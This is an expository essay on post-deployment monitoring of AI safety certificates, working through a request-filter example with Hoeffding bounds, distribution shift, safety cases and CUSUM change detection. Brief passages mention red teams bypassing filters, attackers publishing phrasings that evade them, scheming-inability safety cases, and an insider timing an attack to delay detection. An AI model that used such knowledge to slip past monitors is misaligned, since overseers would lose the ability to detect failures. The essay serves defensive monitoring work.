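# Detecting when a deployed AI model's safety certificate no longer holds

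## What a safety certificate says and what it assumes

A safety certificate for an AI system is a guarantee established before deployment. It may be a limit on how often the system errs, a proof that a robot stays inside a safe region, or a written argument that a product is acceptably safe. Developers and regulators rely on such guarantees when they decide whether to deploy. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the world, the users and the system's own components, and all three keep changing after deployment. When an assumption fails, there is often no visible sign, because the system keeps running and the certificate stays on file. Statisticians, control engineers, drug regulators and safety engineers have all worked on detecting such failures, mostly under different names.

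A certificate has three parts: a claim about the system that is either true or false, a proof of that claim or evidence that gives it some level of confidence, and the assumptions under which the proof or evidence supports the claim. How these parts fit together depends on the kind of certificate, and they are easiest to separate in a statistical one.

### A statistical bound on a request filter

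Take a company that runs a chat model and puts a filter in front of it. The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories: it reads each request and either blocks it as harmful or lets it through. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, describes such a guardrail model as a classifier with one job, which is to decide whether a piece of content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the work of tuning filters of this sort against two errors: false positives, where the classifier fires on content it should leave alone, and false negatives, where it misses content it should catch. The company in this example certifies only its misses. It claims that the filter misses at most 2 percent of harmful requests. (A filter that blocked everything would satisfy that claim, so a real company would want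 a limit on false positives as well.)

To support the claim, the company gathers 10,000 harmful requests that it did not use in building the filter. A human reviewer gives each request a label, which is the correct answer for that case. The filter lets 70 of them through, or 0.7 percent. But the claim is about the distribution that these requests were sampled from, meaning which harmful requests arrive and how often. The risk, written R, is the average miss rate over that distribution. A lucky sample can make R look lower than it is.

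Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give the general form of the guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most ε. In the example ε is 2 percent and δ is 5 percent, which gives 95 percent confidence. Their simplest route to such a guarantee is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to fall below its true mean. Score each request 1 if the filter misses it and 0 if the filter catches it, and write R̂ for the observed average. Then

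P(R̂ ≤ R − x) ≤ exp(−2nx²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for x gives the safety margin to add to the observed rate:

x = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 2.996. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0122, or 1.22 percentage points. The upper bound is therefore 0.70 + 1.22 = 1.92 percent, and the company can issue its certificate. The margin was small, since the model could have had no more than 77 misses and still passed.

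Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound. Bates and colleagues include it for illustration, but for yes-or-no errors like these they recommend an exact binomial calculation, which puts the bound for 70 misses in 10,000 at about 0.85 percent. The difference matters most for small test sets. With no misses, Hoeffding's inequality requires 3,745 test requests to bring the bound down to 2 percent, while the exact method requires 149. The company in the example keeps the looser bound, which anyone can check with a pocket calculator.

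The 95 percent confidence level describes the uncertainty from choosing test requests at random. If the company repeated the test many times with fresh samples from the same distribution, the bound would fall below the true risk in at most 5 percent of the repetitions. The calculation does not cover future changes, so the 95 percent is not the probability that the filter will still perform next year.

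The certificate depends on an unchanging distribution in two ways. First, Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws from a single distribution, so 10,000 paraphrases of fifty attacks would not qualify. Second, R is an average over the distribution that produced the test set, so it equals the miss rate in service only if future harmful requests come from that same distribution. Bates and colleagues note that the model's training data may come from anywhere, but the calibration data (here the 10,000 test requests) and the later cases must share a distribution. Testing a million requests would shrink the margin to 0.12 points, but the result would still be a bound for the old distribution. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use the term "static risk control" for the practice in which a developer computes a setting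 once and then uses it indefinitely.

Test data can differ substantially from real use from the first day of deployment. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main safety benchmark consists of conversations chosen because existing models handled them badly, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. A test set that is harder than ordinary use probably overstates the error rate, but there is no theorem for deriving a bound for ordinary use from its result.

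### A proof about motion

A safety certificate for a machine that moves can be backed by a theorem. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone in a cluttered warehouse whose floor plan changes over time. The drone's developer finds a barrier function, a score of danger that on average does not rise as the drone moves, and uses it to derive a minimum probability that the drone never leaves the safe region. This minimum depends on where the flight begins. It might be 99 percent from the middle of an aisle and 90 percent from a spot beside the shelves. The theorem relies on assumptions about how the drone responds to its controller and how random disturbances behave. If someone moves the shelves, the theorem is still true of the old layout but does not cover the new one.

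Some safety proofs involve no probability. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) defines a system as safe if it never reaches an unsafe state from any starting point in one stated set, under any sequence of inputs from another. This is a strong guarantee, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the stated set, and the proof gives no estimate of what happens if one occurs.

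Developers often learn the barrier function from data, which introduces a further weakness. Finite data leave gaps, simulations differ from reality, and neural networks are hard to verify formally. Cao and colleagues point out that the condition the proof depends on can then fail in some places, even though it appeared to hold on the training data. Such a certificate may already be false when it is issued, without any change in the world.

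### A written safety case

Most claims about a large AI system are too broad for one bound or theorem, so engineers write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the standard definition of a safety case as a structured and evidence-backed argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". It traces the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines evidence as artefacts such as test results, and an argument as the reasoning that links the evidence to a claim. The safety case forms a tree, with one broad claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom.

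Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work one out for a setting close to the request filter. A hypothetical developer argues that its safeguards, which include a classifier on every request, keep the risk of large-scale misuse below a threshold. A red team, people whose job is to get around the safeguards, measures how much effort that takes, and a quantitative model converts the effort into an estimate of risk. Several of the assumptions appear in the tree as claims in their own right:

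- the test requests represent what misusers would really ask;
- the safeguards in the test are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones;
- the model behaves in the test as it does in service;
- the safeguards stay in place and keep working for as long as the deployment lasts.

The filter's 1.92 percent would be one piece of evidence near the bottom of such a tree. The Hoeffding calculation's assumption that future requests will be like past ones would become a numbered line that a reviewer can challenge. However, the whole argument usually has no single confidence level, so its strength is a matter of judgement. The system card for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* similarly presents a safety claim along with its assumptions. OpenAI claims that, with its safeguards in place, users cannot cause severe harm through the routes in its threat model. It adds that the analysis is sensitive to assumptions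 about attackers' motives, resources and effort, which it intends to revisit as conditions change.

Some safety cases include a time limit among their conditions. An example case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) covers a system for three months. If the system moves to a new version of the underlying model, it must be revalidated before it may merge changes again. Google DeepMind set a less precise limit in its case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to scheme (pursue goals covertly against its developer's intentions). That case extends to "immediate successors" within four months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that this limit is informal and has no measurable criterion behind it. The objection is reasonable, since a developer spends those months trying to increase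 some of the capabilities that the argument requires the model to lack. Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the moment of deployment, whereas established practice is to maintain the document from early development until the system is retired.

### How the assumptions fail

Drift is any change after certification in the inputs, the correct answers, the system around the model, or the people using or attacking it. Part of the vocabulary comes from probability. Write X for an input and Y for its correct answer. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

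P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y).

P(X) is how often each input occurs, P(Y) is how often each answer is correct, and the vertical bar means "given". *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which of these probabilities changes.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone. For example, users of the chat model might start writing in a slang, or a mixture of languages, that was rare in the test set. The same requests are still harmful, but the filter misses more of them when they are written this way. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests now arrive in the new style, and the filter misses 15 percent of those and still misses 0.7 percent of the rest. The overall miss rate becomes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.13 percent, and the certificate's claim is false.

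The frequency of outcomes can change too, which statisticians call label shift or prior probability shift. Whether a shift breaks a certificate depends on what the certificate claims. For example, harmful requests might rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred after a news event. In the pure form of label shift, as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines it, the inputs within each class keep their distribution, so the filter still misses 0.7 percent of harmful requests and the certificate's claim remains true. But the filter now lets through about 70 harmful requests in every million requests, up from 7.

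In concept drift, the correct answer changes while the inputs look the same. For example, a routine question about a chemical can become a harmful request because someone has published a way to misuse the chemical, or because the company has rewritten its policy. Monitoring the inputs cannot detect pure concept drift. OpenAI notes in its system card that its policies, graders and datasets all evolve, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

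Real events seldom cause only one kind of shift. The same news story may bring both more harmful requests and new wording, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is too narrow for common tasks.

A certificate can also fail because someone alters the system. Many filters take as input embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents text, and an update to that model can change the numbers. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such changes by disturbing the embeddings that feed a toxicity classifier. The classifier's score fell from at least 85 percent to about 50 percent, the level of guesswork, while its average stated confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Sahoo and colleagues describe the disturbance as about one degree of rotation,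 but their formula for random noise gives a much larger one, since 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates adds up to a length of roughly 0.6 against an embedding of length 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a classifier can collapse while its confidence stays high, but weak evidence about how far a real update moves the embeddings.

Smaller changes can do similar damage. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested reasoning models as safety filters, with output capped at 16 tokens (word fragments). Three of the models returned no valid score in 100 attempts because their hidden reasoning used up the allowance. Software that reads an empty reply as a default score would report no problem.

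Attackers adapt by deliberately looking for the filter's weak spots, which makes this change different from a drift in slang. Clymer and colleagues expect the effectiveness of safeguards to change as the pool of adversaries grows, and Anthropic makes a similar allowance in its report on its ASL-3 safeguards. If someone publishes a phrasing that always gets past the filter, the total miss rate will exceed 2 percent once a little over 1.3 percent of harmful requests use it, even if the filter works as well as before on the rest.

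### Hypothesis tests and false alarms

The filter gives no sign of this by itself. Leong observes that a classifier whose accuracy has slipped from 95 to 80 percent produces no error signal unless labels arrive, which rarely happens in real time in production. Someone has to collect evidence and decide when it is strong enough to act on.

The usual tool is a hypothesis test. It starts from a default statement, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only when the data would be improbable if it were true. The company's certification was a test of this kind. Its null hypothesis was that the filter misses more than 2 percent of harmful requests, and 70 misses in 10,000 were few enough to reject it with at most a 5 percent chance of error. For a deployed system, Timans and colleagues reverse the hypotheses, so the null hypothesis is that the risk is under control, and rejecting it raises an alarm.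 They cap the probability of a false alarm, which is one raised while the miss rate is still within its limit, because alarms are expensive and may, for example, stop a production line.

Swapping the hypotheses shifts the burden of proof, so the filter that had to be shown safe before deployment is now presumed safe until the data show otherwise. Suppose reviewers label 100 fresh harmful requests and find that the filter missed 3. A filter with a true miss rate of exactly 2 percent would miss 3 or more in about a third of such samples, so a test that allows a 5 percent chance of false alarm would not raise an alarm. The same result would have fallen far short of earning the certificate, because the Hoeffding bound on the miss rate is 15.2 percent.

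## Expiry, loss of support and harmless change

Labelling 100 fresh requests tests the certificate's claim. The company could also test the certificate's assumptions, for example by comparing this month's requests with those in the test set. The two tests can produce different results, because an assumption can fail while the claim stays true.

Expiry is the moment from which the certificate's claim is false, whether or not anyone has noticed. Loss of support is the moment from which one of its assumptions is false, so that the claim may still be true but the certificate no longer guarantees it. For the request filter, let P₀ be the distribution of harmful requests behind the test set, Pₜ the distribution at time t, and Rₜ the filter's average miss rate over Pₜ. Then

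expiry: the first t at which Rₜ > 2 percent;

loss of support: the first t at which Pₜ ≠ P₀.

A change to the filter, or to the policy that defines a harmful request, is also a loss of support. This gives four combinations:

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions hold** | Sound: the filter misses 0.7 percent | False from the start: the filter misses 2.1 percent and passed by luck |
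| **An assumption is false** | Benign drift: a new slang raises misses to 1.4 percent | Harmful drift: more of the same slang raises misses to 2.1 percent |

The certificate is sound as long as harmful requests are still drawn from P₀. P₀ describes only the mix of harmful requests, so their number can rise and harmless traffic can change in any way without making the certificate unsound.

In the earlier slang example, a tenth of harmful requests arrived in the new style and the claim became false. If only 5 percent use the slang, and the filter still misses 15 percent of those, the miss rate is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 15 = 1.415 percent. The certificate has lost its support, but its claim is still true, so the drift is benign. The drift becomes harmful when the slang reaches about 9.1 percent of harmful requests.

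A claim can also be false even when every assumption holds, because the 95 percent confidence level leaves a small chance of certifying a bad filter. The company's test of 10,000 requests makes that chance negligible. But the exact binomial method also certifies a filter that misses none of 149 requests, and a filter with a true miss rate of 2.1 percent would miss none with probability 0.979¹⁴⁹, or about 4.2 percent.

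A claim that is true on the first day stays true as long as nothing it depends on changes. A certificate that starts out true therefore never expires before it loses support. A company that could monitor every assumption would always have warning of expiry, but some assumptions can't be checked from the model's inputs.

### Unchanged inputs and a false claim

Concept drift alone can make the claim false, as when the routine chemical questions in the earlier example become harmful overnight. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are harmful and the filter misses 7 of them, or 0.7 percent. If 30 chemical questions that the filter lets through now also count as harmful, it misses 37 of 1,030, or 3.6 percent, but every statistic computed from inputs and scores stays the same.

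In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) produced this situation artificially with 1.37 million consumer loans. He tracked the input features, the model's scores, and two measures of its confidence. When he altered only the relation between the inputs and the outcomes, none of these measures changed at all in any time window. This was guaranteed because none of them uses outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result as a structural check.

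Correct answers can also change for clerical reasons. *Longitudinal Model Shifts* compares hospital models whose labels come from different sources, and its discussion suggests that changes in coding policy are more likely to affect diagnoses taken from discharge codes than those computed from laboratory values.

### From "drift was detected" to "the certificate is void"

It is tempting to go straight from an alarm about the inputs to a verdict on the certificate. Written out, the argument is:

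1. A monitor has raised an alarm about the inputs.
2. The alarm is correct, so the distribution of inputs has changed.
3. The certificate assumed that this distribution would stay the same.
4. A certificate with a false assumption is void.
5. Therefore the certificate is void.

The alarm may be false, in which case the argument fails. The monitor may also be tracking the wrong distribution. For example, a monitor on all traffic could raise an alarm every September when students return with homework questions, even though the filter's certificate doesn't depend on any assumptions about harmless requests. The main problem is that "void" is ambiguous. Premise 4 is true by definition if "void" means that the certificate no longer guarantees its claim, but mistaken if it means that the claim is false.

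Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2021), in *MLDEMON*, a method for deciding when to buy labels, argue that feature drift is "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a predictor of a change in accuracy. The chemical questions show that it is not necessary, and there is plenty of evidence that it is not sufficient. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested drift detectors on 14 shifts with models that predict from tabular data. In one shift, on the Adult income dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points, yet 12 of the 15 standard detectors raised an alarm essentially every time.

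The reason is simple when the correct answers stay fixed. Let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. The error rate is the probability of landing in M, so the change in error is

Pₜ(M) − P₀(M).

Inputs can shift by any amount outside M without affecting it. But a detector that compares whole distributions responds to all of these shifts, and without labels it cannot directly locate M.

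The visible size of a change is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, fed distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Only moving the digit within the frame consistently did serious damage to the network's performance, though to a person it looks like the mildest distortion.

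Hospital studies have found both harmless and harmful changes. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a chest X-ray classifier through the arrival of COVID-19. Their detector picked up the change in the images after a delay, but the classifier's ability to rank positive cases above negative ones, averaged over 14 findings, stayed about the same. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* found that a blood-culture tool also kept its performance for a year, although 328 of its patients had COVID-19, a disease absent from its training data. A clerical change was more harmful: *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* reports that predictions of heart failure and stroke deteriorated rapidly from October to December 2015,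 just after the switch from one set of diagnosis codes to another.

### Why a lost assumption still matters

The objection shows that loss of support is different from expiry, but not that loss of support is harmless. In the slang example, the miss rate of 1.4 percent depended on the filter missing 15 percent of requests in slang, which the company has never measured. If the true figure were 30 percent, the overall miss rate would be about 2.2 percent and the claim would be false. The company cannot tell which figure is right from its 10,000 test requests, because they contain almost no slang. The 2 percent claim may still be true, but the company no longer has its original reason to believe it.

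Watching the assumptions also saves time where labels are slow or expensive to obtain. Kore and colleagues recommend using drift detection in such settings as a prompt to measure performance again. That seems the right use of an input alarm, because it justifies a retest that can show whether the certificate has expired.

There is a difficulty with this reply. Taken literally, the assumption that Pₜ equals P₀ fails almost immediately, since people never send exactly the same mix of requests twice. A certifier can get around this by assuming less. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of cases. Each request scores either 0 or 1, so while the filter and the policy stay fixed,

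Rₜ ≤ R₀ + d.

Ginart and colleagues use the same fact to bound how fast accuracy can change. With the Hoeffding bound of 1.92 percent, the claim stays supported only if the shift d is at most 0.08 percentage points, whereas the exact binomial bound of 0.85 percent allows a shift of up to 1.15 points. But d is very hard to estimate for free text, so the company would probably have to defend its figure by argument.

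### Testing the data and testing the performance

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, make the distinction between changed data and worse performance the basis of a monitoring scheme. They are writing about clinical prediction models, and they cite a review in which only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with hypothesis tests that have stated error rates. Their test for a change in the data has the null hypothesis

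p₀ = p₁,

where p₀ and p₁ are the distributions before and after deployment. Their test for a decline in performance has the null hypothesis

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ,

where M is a performance score such as accuracy and τ is the largest acceptable drop. Rejecting the hypothesis of unchanged data therefore settles nothing about the drop.

Dolin and colleagues also describe a test of performance against a fixed minimum, which corresponds more closely to expiry. Suppose the filter's miss rate rises from 0.7 to 1.6 percent. A test that tolerates a rise of half a percentage point should eventually raise an alarm, while a test against the 2 percent limit should not. The certificate has not expired, though the company may well want to know that the miss rate has more than doubled.

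They prefer this approach to continual learning, in which a model updates itself as data arrive, partly because a model that keeps changing is hard to audit. They also prefer it to methods that look for any change in the data stream. A simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas supports this second preference. It applied such a method, with access to the correct labels, to one slow drift that left the error rate acceptable and another that raised it substantially. The evidence curves looked much alike because the method tests the null hypothesis that nothing has changed, which was false in both cases.

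The weak point in the scheme is the order of the tests. In Dolin and colleagues' workflow, a hospital tests performance after it finds a significant change in the data. Their data tests include one for concept drift, but that test needs labels. If a hospital ran only the label-free tests to save on labelling, it would never reach the performance test when the correct answers changed but the inputs did not. Ginart and colleagues warn about this arrangement. Some labelling therefore has to continue on a schedule that does not depend on the input monitors.

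### Hard cases

The definitions so far treat "the miss rate" as a single number. Suppose the filter handles 50,000 harmful requests with a miss rate of 1 percent, and then 5,000 with a miss rate of 6 percent. It has missed 500 + 300 = 800 of 55,000, an average of 1.45 percent. A claim about the average since deployment is still true, while a claim about the current rate became false 5,000 requests ago. The average will not reach 2 percent until the filter has handled 12,500 requests at the higher rate and missed 750 of them. In general, after N cases at a rate r₀, a rise to r₁ takes

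N(ε − r₀) / (r₁ − ε)

further cases to push the average up to the limit ε. A filter with ten times as long a good record would take ten times as long to show the problem. The failure is silent even though reviewers have found and counted every miss, because the reported average stays within its limit.

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor this running average when the data may keep drifting, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also averages over all time steps so far. They have good reason to, because a single case is not enough to estimate the rate at the moment it arrives, and pooling recent cases means assuming that the rate held roughly steady while they arrived. The running average needs no such assumption, but it is a poor match for a certificate that people rely on today.

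An average over users can hide a failure in the same way. If 5 percent of harmful requests are in one language and the filter misses 20 percent of those but only 0.7 percent of the rest, the overall miss rate is 1.67 percent, which doesn't reveal the failure in that language. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a hospital model with 85 percent accuracy at one site and 83 percent at another, a small difference that could conceal a large drop for some patients. Their method requires an expert to set in advance the smallest group that matters and the largest tolerable decline. A rule like this is necessary because a company that chooses groups after seeing the results can always find one that fails, such as the requests that the filter missed. Once the groups are set, monitoring each one is straightforward in principle. *Detecting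 and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) does this for sensitivity, the share of cancers that a model catches.

The total can also become wrong when no group's error rate has changed. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital that checks alerts for 90 men and 10 women each month, and finds 7 and 2 false ones. That is 9 percent overall. If the patient population becomes 90 percent female and the hospital keeps its old sampling scheme, it will go on reporting 9 percent when the true figure is about 19 percent. (Kore and colleagues give 9.8 and 23 percent, apparently by dividing false alerts by correct ones.)

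Some drift reverses. Both Dolin and colleagues and Podkopaev and Ramdas mention the flu season. Suppose the filter misses 1 percent of harmful requests for nine months of the year and 3 percent every summer. If traffic is even throughout the year, the yearly average is 1.5 percent and a yearly claim stays true. A monthly claim becomes false each June and true again each September, so expiry can be temporary. Support can also return if the requests go back to P₀, but the company would need evidence that they had. A company that retests only in January would find a miss rate of 1 percent each time and would not detect the summer failures.

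A certificate that was false from the start triggers no alarm for a different reason. Input monitors have no shift to detect, and the true miss rate is the same as it was before deployment. To find the fault, the company has to measure the miss rate on fresh labelled requests and compare it with the 2 percent limit rather than with the earlier rate.

Rare catastrophes are the most difficult case. Suppose the company claims that fewer than one request in ten million leads to a catastrophe. After n requests without one, the exact 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, so the claim needs about 30 million requests without a catastrophe to support it. If the true rate then rises to one in a million, the claim is false, but there is still a 37 percent chance that the next million requests will produce no catastrophe for anyone to notice.

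Safety engineers respond by watching for earlier signs. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators, measured quantities with thresholds tied to claims in a safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that under the standard a developer cannot rely only on indicators of past incidents and must also use leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. For the filter, a leading indicator might be the time a red team needs to get past it. Ratiu and colleagues caution that a claim can be false while all its indicators stay within their thresholds. Still, for claims about catastrophe, signs of lost support are often the only warning before the harm.

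### What the certifier must write down

Whether a certificate has expired can depend on which error it limits. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a tool that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which patients will die or enter hospital within 90 days. By their figures, the tool classified 89.87 percent of patients correctly in both 2016 and 2020, but the share of patients flagged as high-risk who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent. The average predicted risk was 3.7 percent in both years, while the actual rate fell from 3.8 to 3.0 percent. A certificate that at least 15 percent of flagged patients would die or enter hospital would therefore have expired by 2020, even though a certificate for 89 percent accuracy would still have held.

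The certifier therefore has to state which risk the claim limits, over which period, and for which groups. For the filter, a complete claim might read: "In each calendar month, the filter misses at most 2 percent of the requests that our policy of 1 March defines as harmful, both overall and in every language that accounts for at least 5 percent of those requests." This takes more work to check than the original claim, because the company now needs at least 149 labelled harmful requests in each of those languages every month.

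## The trade-off between false alarms and delay

Once a company has written down its claim, it has to decide how much evidence against the claim should trigger an alarm. A hypothesis test is enough for a single batch of 100 labelled requests, but monitoring means repeating the decision for each new batch. If the company tested a fresh batch every week with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it would raise one about every 20 weeks while the claim still held. If it required much stronger evidence, it could miss a real change for months. The theory of quickest detection covers rules that minimize the delay for a given rate of false alarms.

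The theory assumes that observations X₁, X₂, and so on arrive one at a time. For the request filter, each observation is a reviewer's verdict on whether the filter caught a harmful request. The first ν observations come from a distribution f₀ and all later ones from a different distribution f₁. The change point ν is unknown, and it is infinite if the distribution never changes. After each observation, a stopping rule decides whether to raise an alarm, using only the observations so far. T is the number of observations at the alarm. If T is larger than ν, the detection delay is T − ν. Otherwise, the alarm is false.

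*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with a stream of noisy measurements, with a standard deviation of 1, whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 after about 500 observations. The shift is too small to see in a plot. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations after it occurred. With a threshold of 1, the same monitor would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

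### Deriving CUSUM

The monitor in that illustration was CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It follows from a comparison of probabilities. Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in the filter's miss rate from 2 percent, the most that the certificate allows, to 4 percent. After n labelled requests, it compares two explanations of the data: that the change came just before request k, and that there has been no change. Requests before k are equally probable under both explanations, so they cancel. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is therefore a sum over the later requests:

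Z_k + Z_{k+1} + … + Z_n, where Z_i = ln( f₁(X_i) / f₀(X_i) ).

A miss contributes ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693. A catch contributes ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206, because catches are slightly less common after the change.

The company does not know k, so it tries every value and keeps the largest sum, W_n. It also includes an empty sum of zero, for the possibility that the change is still to come. When another observation arrives, every existing sum gains the same amount, so the largest one stays the largest, and the only new competitor is the empty sum. The company can therefore forget all the old data and update a single number:

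W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + Z_n), with W₀ = 0.

CUSUM raises an alarm when W_n reaches a threshold b. The table shows W_n over 90 requests, with misses at requests 10, 60, 75, 80 and 90. Here b is 2, which is far too low for real use but keeps the example short.

| Requests | Result | Change in the sum | Sum afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | caught | none, since the sum cannot go below 0 | 0 |
| 10 | missed | +0.693 | 0.693 |
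| 11–59 | caught | −0.0206 each until the sum reaches 0 | 0 |
| 60 | missed | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 61–74 | caught | −0.289 | 0.404 |
| 75 | missed | +0.693 | 1.098 |
| 76–79 | caught | −0.082 | 1.015 |
| 80 | missed | +0.693 | 1.708 |
| 81–89 | caught | −0.186 | 1.523 |
| 90 | missed | +0.693 | 2.216: alarm |

Without the reset to zero, the sum would have been only 1.71 after request 90, because the good record before request 60 would still have lowered it. The running average since deployment was slow to reveal a failure for the same reason. The last request at which the sum was zero, here request 60, also gives an estimate of when the trouble began.

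### Measuring false alarms and delay

Page measured false alarms by the average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Xie and colleagues note that when the threshold is high, the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed. A monitor with an average run length of one million therefore has about a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in its first 100,000 observations, and a 63 percent chance in its first million. A company that finds the average run length too vague can instead limit the probability of a false alarm in any window of a chosen length. Tze Leung Lai proposed this criterion in 1998, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025).

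Delay is harder to reduce to one number, because it depends on when the change happens and on what the monitor saw beforehand. Page considered only a change at the very start. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed a worst case over both. For each change point, his measure takes the earlier observations that lead to the longest average delay, and then it takes the worst change point:

Lorden's delay = sup over ν of ess sup E_ν[ (T − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, X_ν ].

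Here "sup" means the largest value, "ess sup" means the largest value over histories while ignoring those of probability zero, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Moshe Pollak's measure, from 1985, is less pessimistic. It still takes the worst change point, but it averages over all the histories that have not already caused an alarm:

Pollak's delay = sup over ν of E_ν[ T − ν | T > ν ].

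Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe George Moustakides's interpretation of the two measures. Lorden's delay is the longest an adversary can cause by choosing the moment of the change while watching the observations. Pollak's delay is the longest that can be caused by an adversary who knows how the rule performs but cannot see the data. In the filter example, Lorden's measure would cover an insider who reads the reviewers' verdicts and waits for a good moment to release a new attack. An outsider who cannot see the verdicts is closer to Pollak's case. Both measures account only for the worst timing, because the theory fixes f₁ in advance, while a real attacker can also choose what the change looks like.

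For CUSUM, the two measures give the same number. The worst time for a change is when the sum is at zero, and CUSUM starts at zero. A company can therefore estimate its worst-case delay by simulating a change at the first observation.

### The best possible rules

In the early 1960s Albert Shiryaev solved a version of the problem in which the change comes at a random time, with the same small probability ρ before each observation. His rule tracks p, the probability, given the data so far, that the change has already happened. At each step it allows for a new change, which raises p to p + (1 − p)ρ. It then multiplies the odds of a change by f₁/f₀. In the filter example, a miss doubles the odds and a catch lowers them by about 2 percent. If the company raises an alarm when p reaches 99 percent, the probability that the alarm is false is at most 1 percent. Shiryaev proved that no rule with the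 same probability of false alarm has a shorter average delay. To use the rule, though, the company would need to know ρ, which here means how often someone finds a new way past the filter.

CUSUM does not need that number. Page designed it as a practical scheme, without a proof that it was the best one. The proofs came later, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) recount in *Beyond boundaries*. In 1971 Lorden showed that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal under his own measure, meaning that the ratio of its delay to the shortest possible delay approaches 1 as the average run length grows. In 1986 Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's measure for every average run length.

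Pollak's measure turned out to be more difficult. The main candidate was the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all the possible change points, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest:

R_n = (1 + R_{n−1}) × f₁(X_n) / f₀(X_n), with R₀ = 0.

While nothing has changed, R grows by an average of one per observation. It therefore takes at least B observations on average to reach a threshold of B, which makes the rule easy to calibrate. Under Pollak's measure, the rule's delay is within a constant of the best possible. Variants that start R above zero come closer, and the gap shrinks to zero as the average run length grows. These results don't identify the best rule for a particular finite average run length.

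*Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, September 2026) settled that question with an exact characterisation for any finite run length. Tajer describes a rule by its probability of not having raised an alarm after each possible history. He fixes a delay and finds the longest run length that any rule can achieve with it, instead of minimising the delay for a given run length. Both the run length and the limits on delay are then linear in these probabilities, which makes the problem much easier. The answer to the original problem is the smallest delay that allows the required run length. The resulting rules resemble Shiryaev–Roberts, but their weights and thresholds can vary over time.

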